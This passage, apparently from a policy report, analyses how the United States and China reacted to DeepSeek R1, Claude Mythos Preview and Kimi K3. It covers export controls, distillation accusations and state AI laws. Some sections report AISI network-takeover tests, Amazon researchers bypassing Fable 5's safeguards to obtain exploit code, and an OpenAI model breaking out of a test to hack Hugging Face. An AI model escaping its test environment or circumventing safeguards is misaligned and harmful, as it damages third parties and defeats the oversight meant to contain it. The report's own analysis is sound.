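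OpenAI wrote in its submission that R1 was noteworthy "not because of its capabilities", which it considered at best equal to those of several American models, but as "a gauge of the state of this competition". It concluded that "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing." It also called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled but gave no evidence for this. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder, funded DeepSeek.

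OpenAI used the threat from China to support most of its requests:

| Request | How OpenAI linked it to China | What the government did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | State rules bind American companies more than Chinese ones | Threatened funding in July; ordered lawsuits in December |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the data anyway | Made no proposal in the Action Plan |
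| Faster permits and more power for data centres | Investment will otherwise go to projects backed by the Communist Party | Proposed faster permits in the Action Plan |
| Tests of foreign models | China could make DeepSeek manipulate its models | CAISI tested DeepSeek's models |

OpenAI's argument about copyright depended most directly on R1. The company wrote that DeepSeek's rapid advances showed that America's lead was "far from guaranteed". It added that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use all the data they liked while American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted work. Publishers were suing OpenAI at the time for using their work, so it had a large financial interest in how the copyright question was settled.

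Most of these requests were older than R1, which gave OpenAI a new example for a case it was already making. OpenAI told the White House that it had derived its proposals from its *Economic Blueprint*, updating only those on copyright. It had published the *Blueprint* on 13 January, a week before DeepSeek released R1.

Other companies drew different lessons from R1, and each lesson suited the company that drew it. Anthropic, which doesn't publish its models' parameters, argued that R1 made chip controls more important. Meta, which did publish them, said that the world would adopt an open standard and that it should be American. Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips in China, warned against leaving that market to Chinese chipmakers. These companies would have agreed more if R1 alone had determined their responses.

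### The order against state AI laws

Federal officials had few AI rules left to remove by the end of 2025, but the states kept proposing new ones. In March, OpenAI counted 781 state bills on AI. By December, Sacks cited more than 1,000, a figure that *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) calls often repeated but disputed.

On 11 December Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" laws, and states with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband funding. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law that would override state AI rules, except on subjects such as child safety and the states' own purchases of AI.

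A president alone can't cancel state laws. OpenAI had acknowledged in a March footnote that overriding them would take an act of Congress. Congress had already refused twice to pass one, according to Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, whom Hendrix quotes. Trump didn't have the votes in Congress, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding.

In his executive order to block state AI regulations, Trump wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", without naming China or DeepSeek. But at the signing he said, "China is unified because they have one vote and that's President Xi", according to NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025). ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025) reports that he also told reporters "there's only going to be one winner" and that companies couldn't invest if they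 needed approval from 50 states.

Trump named China when he made the decision, but he described how it is governed, which hadn't changed, rather than anything a Chinese laboratory had recently done. R1 was almost 11 months old by then. The more immediate causes were the growing number of state bills, the failure in Congress and what Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* describes as months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture-capital firm Andreessen co-founded.

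Armstrong and colleagues' model predicted that news of a close race would create pressure to loosen safety rules. R1 helped create such pressure in 2025, mostly by giving companies a better argument for loosening them. It is harder to find a federal rule that was dropped because of R1, since Trump had already promised to abolish Biden's AI order. The order against state AI laws is the best candidate for a policy that depended on R1, because Trump hadn't campaigned on it and its supporters relied heavily on the comparison with China.

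### How China responded to its own success

The Chinese government noticed DeepSeek before American investors did. On 20 January, the day R1 came out, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business people for comments on his annual report. Li's office must have invited him because of DeepSeek's earlier work.

On 17 February Xi Jinping met the heads of leading private companies in Beijing, including Liang and the founders of Huawei, Tencent and the robot maker Unitree. Jack Ma also attended. He founded Alibaba and Ant Group, which the government had punished during its crackdown on technology firms. Xi told the executives that it was a good time for private companies to show what they could do.

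Singer and Sheehan think R1's success surprised China's leaders, and they list invitations like these among the signs of the leadership's new confidence. The weak economy gave Xi another reason to hold the meeting. He had last held a similar one in November 2018, when private companies were also worried about slow growth and American tariffs. Many of the guests in 2025 had little to do with AI. DeepSeek probably made the meeting more triumphant, but Xi might well have held it anyway.

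Local adoption is easier to attribute to R1, because officials and companies were installing R1 itself. Within weeks the three big state-owned telecoms companies offered it through their cloud services, and carmakers and hospitals announced that they were using it. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI civil servants" built on DeepSeek's models to help with tasks such as processing documents. Because R1 was open-weight, a local government could run it at low cost on its own machines without paying DeepSeek. Beijing had already announced AI+, its policy of spreading AI through the economy, in March 2024, so R1 sped up an existing programme. Some of the announcements may have been for show, as local officials had an interest in appearing enthusiastic.

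In this rush, China was responding to its own advance, so it isn't an action-reaction dynamic. A country's success can convince its investors and officials that more effort will pay off, and it then does more whether or not its rival responds. Richardson's equations have no term for this effect. Someone who looked only for an American cause of the increase in Chinese activity after January 2025 might have attributed it to Stargate and missed R1.

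Alibaba's spending plan could fit either explanation. On 24 February, a week after Ma's appearance with Xi, the company said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten. R1 had increased demand for AI in China, which Alibaba could meet through its cloud business, and Alibaba's own models had to compete with DeepSeek's. Alibaba could also see how much its American counterparts were spending. Amazon intended to spend nearly twice as much in 2025 as Alibaba planned to spend over three years.

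## China after Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software weaknesses and using them to break into computers. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations and launched it with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival laboratories and other companies.

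Chinese laboratories could neither watch Mythos at work, as anyone could with AlphaGo, nor download it, as anyone could with R1. Anthropic kept the parameters to itself and had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, so they had little chance to distil the model either. A Chinese laboratory that wanted a similar model would have had to build most of it alone. Mythos also directly threatened other countries' networks, which gave Beijing a reason to respond even if it didn't care who had the best AI overall.

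### What the model did in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested whether Mythos Preview could completely take over a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, beginning with exploring the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

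| Model | 32-step attack on a company network | Second simulation, aimed at industrial equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished; 16 steps on average | Never finished |
| Mythos Preview, April | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Never finished |
| Mythos Preview, May | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | No success reported |

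AISI made these attacks easier than real ones. It told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones.

GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's April result on the first simulation within about a month, so Anthropic was only briefly the sole company with that ability. OpenAI is also American, however, so as far as these tests show, the United States was still the only country with it.

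### The August report of anxiety in Beijing

On 4 August Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were increasingly anxious about Mythos, in an article that NDTV Profit also ran as *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*. Its main claims come from unnamed people, who said officials feared that someone could use models like Mythos as weapons against China and questioned why Anthropic wouldn't let China use them for normal purposes. They also said Beijing wanted a "win-win" approach at AI talks due to take place before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September.

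China's Foreign Ministry referred Bloomberg's questions to other authorities, and its Commerce Ministry didn't reply. The article quotes one Chinese expert by name, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai. He linked the concern about Anthropic to a broader worry, separate from Mythos's hacking ability, that American AI companies collect customers' data and could share it with their government or military.

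The unnamed sources also said that Beijing was not preparing any immediate action against Anthropic or any other American developer. Officials were drafting responses in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, as the US Treasury secretary had threatened after the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. The options included sanctions and adding American AI companies to a Chinese list of restricted firms. These plans were a reaction to American policy rather than to Mythos's capabilities, and they would have had little immediate effect on Anthropic, which doesn't operate in China.

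### The security minister's essay

Better evidence appeared on 13 September, when Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, published an essay on AI in the magazine of the internet regulator, the CAC. His ministry runs China's intelligence service and secret police. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China.

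A minister had now publicly confirmed that Mythos worried the security services. But hacking was only the second of six risks in Chen's essay, according to *Security Minister Lists "Six Major Risks" of AI*, a summary by the Hong Kong outlet HK01. The first was that "hostile forces" would use AI to spread political rumours cheaply. The others were leaks of secret data, foreign technology monopolies, the strain on social governance, and AI in war.

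Chen's proposals were modest and mostly defensive. He asked for better monitoring, a platform for supervising AI safety, and regular guidance for companies and government departments. Caixin (2026), a Chinese news outlet, presented the essay as part of carrying out the security reforms in China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Chen may therefore have used Mythos as a new example to support an existing programme, much as OpenAI did with R1. A security ministry also has an interest in persuading the leadership that a new technology is dangerous.

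Chen's essay appeared one day after Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for limits on Chinese AI, but it probably wasn't a reply. etnet's *Security Minister on Six Major Risks of AI Development* (2026) notes that Chen's essay was also in the magazine's eighth issue of the year, and a minister is unlikely to have written and published a long article there overnight.

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the New York Times that he saw the essay as proof that China treats foreign AI models as a direct threat, according to World Journal's *Chinese Security Minister Warns AI Could Threaten Communist Party Rule*. He also saw it as a red line for the talks with Washington, where Beijing would put political security ahead of any safety agreement.

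US allies gave similar warnings about hacking. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could change cyberattack and defence within months. Chen's alarm therefore doesn't have to come from a wish to win a race. But China was in a worse position than Britain, because a British institute could test Mythos and learn what to defend against.

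State-media criticism of Anthropic is weaker evidence of a response to Mythos. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, published on 10 June by the state-run Science and Technology Daily, attacked an Anthropic policy paper that asked Washington for tighter chip controls and penalties for distillation. The article called the policy paper a lobbying document by an expensive company that feared cheaper Chinese rivals, and suggested that Anthropic cut its prices. It didn't mention Mythos, although the model had been public knowledge for two months. Chinese writers had also been hostile to Anthropic before Mythos appeared. In March the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found them enjoying the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

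### Money, rules and cyber defence

Nothing in China's public response to Mythos resembles a Sputnik moment. None of the accounts above links new public money to the model, and neither Bloomberg's sources nor the reports on Chen's essay mention chip production, power plants or data centres that China started because of it. This is only limited evidence that no such spending exists, since the essay came just five months after the launch and a government would probably hide money for offensive hacking.

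The CAC issued a new version of its AI governance framework the day after Chen's essay, at the opening of China's National Cybersecurity Week. The new version focuses on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and on AI in robots and other machines. It treats "loss of control" as a central risk. The framework is guidance, not law, and Martin's account doesn't connect it to Mythos.

Chinese officials also worried about domestic models. According to Bloomberg, they had discussed with Alibaba and other companies how to reduce the risks of the companies' increasingly powerful systems. In late July Yuyuantantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed basing access to future models on how powerful and risky they were, an approach similar to the one Anthropic took in releasing Mythos.

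These steps don't fit easily with Singer and Sheehan's theory that Beijing relaxes its rules when it feels technologically behind. Mythos showed that China was behind in at least one important capability, yet officials were talking about more control. Kimi K3 may have restored their confidence by then. A government also has a different reason to regulate a hacking model than a popular chatbot, because its own networks could become less safe if domestic companies freely released similar models.

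The clearest attempt to copy the American example came from the Chinese cybersecurity company 360. On 24 June its founder, Zhou Hongyi, said that China "must have its own Mythos" and warned of "one-way transparency", in which only one side can see the weaknesses in the other's systems. According to China.com's *China Must Have Its Own Mythos* (2026), he announced an AI agent that searches for software flaws, an automated defence system, and an alliance to protect important companies and infrastructure. He cited Glasswing as the reason China needed such an alliance. The alliance's first members included the chipmakers Hygon and Biren and the cloud business of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company.

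Zhou named Mythos when he announced his plans, so they were probably a reaction to it. But 360 may have begun work on the tools before April, since it announced them only 11 weeks after Anthropic's launch. The announcement is also poor evidence of how capable the product is. 360 sells security products and stood to gain from alarm about Mythos. It said that its agent could find flaws as well as Mythos and had found 3,432, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3 per cent. AISI tested whether a model could string together dozens of steps to take over a network, and finding flaws is only part of that.

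### The June suspension of foreign access

The US government briefly tried to keep Anthropic's next models away from all foreigners. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government hadn't published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations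 Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) discussed it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If Anthropic is right, foreigners could already get from a Chinese model anything the bypass gave them, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

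The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. By then Anthropic had added a filter that, by its own account, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised officials earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

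These events involved no Chinese advance. An American company found a weakness in an American model, and Washington used export controls because they were a quick way to stop the model's use. The direct effect on China was also small, because Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies.

It is unclear how Chinese officials viewed the suspension. Chen complained in September about countries that restrict technology and build closed systems in the name of "national security". The June order would fit that complaint, but he doesn't mention it in the long extracts HK01 published. In March, Chinese commentators had argued that American AI was less trustworthy because Washington could force companies to give it access. The suspension strengthened a related argument for Chinese open-weight models, which no government can switch off once users have downloaded them.

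### Whether China is racing toward superintelligence

China's limited response would make sense if its leaders weren't trying to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Di Dongsheng, a professor of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with government officials, argued in September 2025 that the two countries want different things from AI. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares the American approach to a Daoist's quest for immortality. He says Americans expect a general-purpose model to suddenly reach enlightenment and then keep improving itself, and they fear that China will get there first. China, in his account, concentrates on specialised systems that bring practical benefits across the economy.

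Di still wants China to compete. He recommends using subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary". A cheap and capable American open-weight model would be a bigger problem for this plan than a closed one that is good at hacking, which would hardly affect it. By Di's logic, the American advances that matter most to China may therefore not be the ones that attract the most attention.

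He wrote seven months before Mythos, so he can't show that China's leaders kept to this approach afterwards. Limited later evidence suggests they did. The analysts Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo visited Shanghai's big AI conference in July 2026, and Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) compares the exhibition to a tour of the whole Chinese economy, with AI in use across many sectors. But companies go to exhibitions to show what they can sell, so this one wouldn't have revealed a secret effort to build superintelligence.

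Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, who introduced the English translation of Di's essay, agrees that China's leaders seem to favour practical uses. But she thinks Xi has a "no less messianic" belief that AI can solve all the country's problems. That belief could lead him to support more ambitious research if practical uses disappointed him.

Zhou's argument is the main counterexample among the responses to Mythos, since he wanted China to have the capability because the Americans had it. But he was racing to match that one capability, not to build superintelligence, and he rejected what he called the foreign approach of relying on sheer computing power. He proposed combining existing models with experts' experience and databases of known flaws.

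Di's description of national strategy can be accurate even if some Chinese laboratories have more ambitious goals. Americans who equate the laboratories' goals with national strategy often conclude that China will never slow down. The podcaster Nathan Labenz disputes that claim in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, which followed two weeks of meetings in China in July 2026.

Mythos could still lead a cautious government to pursue frontier AI for defence. Chen expects cybersecurity to become a contest of "AI versus AI", and Zhou thinks the only defence against more computing power is more computing power. If they are right, China may need models nearly as good as the best American ones to find its own weaknesses before attackers do. Its policy of spreading AI through the economy would add to that need by giving attackers more systems to target.

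## The United States after Kimi K3, 2026

On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Within a week the White House had accused Moonshot of copying an American model and using forbidden chips, and officials were discussing whether to stop American companies from using Chinese models. By mid-October officials had neither sanctioned Moonshot nor banned its models, and most of the measures under discussion predated K3.

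### How good K3 was

Moonshot says K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would make it the largest open-weight model. On Arena, a platform that ranks AI models, it came first in front-end coding (programming the parts of a website or app that users see). Arena's head said K3 "may be the single biggest release of the year" (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*). On a broader index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, K3 ranked third in July, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

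K3 did much worse on cybersecurity tests, where it trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. It therefore wasn't the Chinese equivalent of Mythos that Zhou Hongyi had called for three weeks earlier. Outsiders couldn't fully check Moonshot's performance claims at first because the company didn't plan to publish the model's parameters until 27 July.

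K3 cost more to use than any earlier Chinese model, but analysts at Bank of America put its price at half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. American technology shares fell that week, much as they had after R1. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one in 2025. He thought K3 mainly threatened the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it could help parts of the AI industry.

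K3's later ranking partly supports him. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. K3 also arrived among several strong Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in July, so some of the American response may have been to the group.

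Many people in Washington were surprised that Kimi K3 seemed to have cut the American lead from months to weeks, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Because K3 changed what people in Washington believed, it is a capability milestone even if the surprise was exaggerated.

### The accusations against Moonshot

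On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, and that the United States could sanction foreign companies for such theft. The next day Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, named Moonshot in a post on X. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* gives his main claims:

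- Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.
- It had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips.
- It had also used GB300 servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to Chinese companies. A government memo reaffirmed the ban in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The best Nvidia chip that Washington licenses for China is the older H200.

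The Chinese government rejected the allegations. It had called earlier distillation claims "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation. The Straits Times reported that Moonshot had still not responded by early October. When Moonshot announced K3, it didn't say what hardware it had used, though it is a partner of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

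The accusers have published very different amounts of support for their claims:

| Accusation | Who made it | What they made public |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot distilled Fable for K3 | Kratsios, July | A post on X |
| Moonshot acquired GB300 servers and used others in Thailand | Kratsios, July | The same post |
| Many Chinese models carry "watermarks" of American ones | Bessent, July | A remark in a television interview |
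| Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to question Claude | Anthropic, February | A count of more than 3.4 million exchanges and a list of the abilities targeted |
| Six Chinese companies distil American models on an industrial scale | Three federal agencies, September | A description of methods, warning signs, targeted models and rough volumes |

Kratsios may have had good intelligence, but nobody outside the government could check it. His claim about Fable also has a timing problem, which some experts raised, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). Anthropic had released Fable only five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, and had switched it off for more than two of those weeks because of the US government's June order. Developers usually take months to train a model as large as K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last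 stages of training, but Fable is unlikely to have been the main source of K3's abilities.

Anthropic's count is more specific, but it predates Fable's release and comes from a competitor. The watermarks don't prove deliberate copying, because traces of an American model's writing can also reach a Chinese model through web pages used in training, as DeepSeek said of V3.

### The September advisory on distillation

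On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of frontier AI models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the American government's most detailed public account of the practice so far. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words and word fragments) from these models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, and thought the Chinese government probably knew.

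Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes the companies' alleged methods. They buy access through "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass requests on to American models and hide the requests' origin. They also spread requests over pools of premium accounts so that no account exceeds its limit, and they remove identifying details. The agencies accused Moonshot of using American models since at least mid-2025 to improve its Kimi models in programming and mathematics. Help Net Security's summary of the advisory doesn't mention Fable, K3 or the chips in Thailand, so it doesn't confirm what Kratsios said about them.

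The agencies advised American companies to watch for accounts that run around the clock, to share information with one another, and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. For example, a company can vary the reasoning it shows for a correct answer, or switch the suspected account to a weaker model without saying so. These changes make the answers less useful as training material, but they could also worsen service for customers who are wrongly suspected.

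The advisory imposed no penalties and required nothing of American companies, but its purpose was openly competitive. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned of campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies".

This effort began before K3. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios had accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" distillation in an April memo. He had also planned to share information about it with American companies. That month, the State Department told its embassies to spread a similar warning. The September advisory largely carried out Kratsios's plan, though K3 may have made it more urgent.

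US officials also changed their argument slightly. In April Kratsios said that distillation let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones, and the State Department said in its cable that such models couldn't reproduce the full performance of the originals. In September the agencies said that distillation had actually narrowed the gap. If the April account was right about K3, Moonshot was further behind than the model's scores suggested.

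### Renting chips abroad

For nearly twenty years the Commerce Department has not counted renting computing power as an export, so a Chinese company can avoid a ban on buying chips by using them remotely in another country. If Kratsios was right, Moonshot may have broken the rules by acquiring GB300 servers, but it is less clear that using other servers in Thailand was illegal.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the department require licences for remote use of controlled chips and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Republican and Democratic senators sponsored a matching bill, but the measure was still pending in early October. Meanwhile, the department was looking for ways to restrict remote access under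 its existing powers.

The House vote came six months before K3, so K3 can't have prompted it. K3 gave the bill's supporters a prominent example, but Congress still hadn't passed the bill by early October. Two other measures preceded K3. In May the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, and on 26 June two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act. That act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

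On 25 September, senators and representatives from both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese-made optical transceivers, which carry data through fibre-optic cables in AI data centres, out of sensitive government systems. AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out* (2026) describes a concern about equipment that has little to do with how well a Chinese model performs.

### Whether Americans may use Chinese models

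K3 had a clearer effect on the debate over Chinese open-weight models. Many American companies use such models because they are cheap. Airbnb's customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, has acknowledged building one of its main products on an earlier Kimi model.

The Trump administration had been considering restrictions on Chinese AI since 2025. The Commerce Department discussed putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would probably have forced American companies to get a licence to use the laboratories' technology. Officials also considered an NSA warning and an order making any American company that hosted a Chinese model legally responsible for its security. In the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, but advisers who wanted light regulation blocked the rules.

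Axios reported on 20 July 2026 that K3 had revived these ideas. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which summarises the report, staff changes also contributed. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who favoured lighter rules, had left, and officials concerned with national security had gained influence. It is therefore hard to say how much of the revival was due to K3, but Axios's sources named it as one of two causes.

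Over the following weeks the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, debated how to respond with Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The administration backed off after protests from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Diplomacy may also have restrained the administration, since industry officials expected no harsh measures before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

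By 15 October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A month later Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a milder measure, which would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The embarrassment might deter companies from using the models. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

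The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had quickly taken the reported ban as a sign of weakness. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who said that the United States feared losing a technological monopoly and that restrictions wouldn't stop China's progress.

### A divided industry

On 24 July Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, posted a letter against "premature restrictions on open models". Microsoft, Meta, IBM and about twenty other companies and groups had also signed it. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports that the signatories wanted the government to deal with stolen technology through narrower legal and commercial measures. They also argued that outside researchers can find and fix an open model's weaknesses.

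An incident that month helped their case. An OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face investigated, safeguards against hacking stopped closed American models from helping, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model.

Start-ups had sent their own letter two days before Huang's. They cited a survey by Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, in which nearly half of the founders who replied said they used open-weight models in their products. The start-ups warned that a ban would leave them with higher costs than foreign competitors, who could still use every model on the market.

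Most of the companies had a financial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic face price pressure from cheap Chinese rivals. The New York Times reported that both were privately lobbying for restrictions, although OpenAI later signed the letter. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the newspaper that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

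Anthropic didn't sign, and on 27 July Dario Amodei replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He admitted that a ban would protect American laboratories from competition but said this had never been his aim. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or severe repression, which stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent.

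Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a ban on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He argued that China makes too few advanced chips to overtake the United States without American ones. Distillation lets China get more out of the chips it has, and he thought it could bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. He was also asking for stricter rules for American laboratories, whereas a simple race model predicts that a company will seek looser rules when a rival has just come closer.

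Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted to compete with Chinese open models by helping American ones. On 10 August, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and he urged Washington to lower the barriers such models face in the United States (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026). Moonshot had announced K3 less than four weeks earlier, so K3 could have affected whether or when Meta released the model, but probably not the decision to build it.

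### Running faster or holding the rival back

After R1, American leaders talked mostly about competing harder. After K3, officials talked mostly about theft, chips and sanctions. The change in what the government did was much smaller:

| Lever | Before K3 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and the Entity List | Considered in 2025 | Threatened in July; no listing by mid-October |
| Limits on American use of Chinese models | Draft rules in 2025, then dropped | Debated and set aside; disclosure rule considered in November |
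| Measures against distillation | White House memo and State Department cable in April | Accusation in July; advisory in September |
| Remote access to chips | Bill passed the House in January | Bill still pending in early October |
| Chip sales to China | H200 licensed, Blackwell banned | No change traceable to K3 |

The administration had also considered restricting Chinese laboratories in 2025, while publicly promising to outpace them. It did not consistently try to hold China back in 2026 either. In the month of K3's release, Nvidia's H200 chips were reaching Chinese buyers under a licence with a 25 per cent surcharge, although a Commerce Department official called the quantity trivial, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.

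New American investment is hard to trace to K3. None of the officials and executives quoted in the dispute announced a data centre, a power plant or a research budget because of K3. The administration's interest in more competitive American models comes closest to such a response, but the AI Action Plan had called for leading American open models a year earlier.

There is no clear case of deregulation either. The companies that wrote to Washington in July were mostly trying to prevent new restrictions. After the attack on Hugging Face, some members of Congress sought more domestic rules and proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts pressure to loosen safety rules when a race looks close, but in July 2026 an American accident increased pressure to tighten them.

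K3's most traceable effects were therefore the public accusation against Moonshot and the revived debate about Chinese models. Both count as intensification because the government did more against its rival than it otherwise would have, and a state can improve its relative position by slowing its rival as well as by advancing faster itself.

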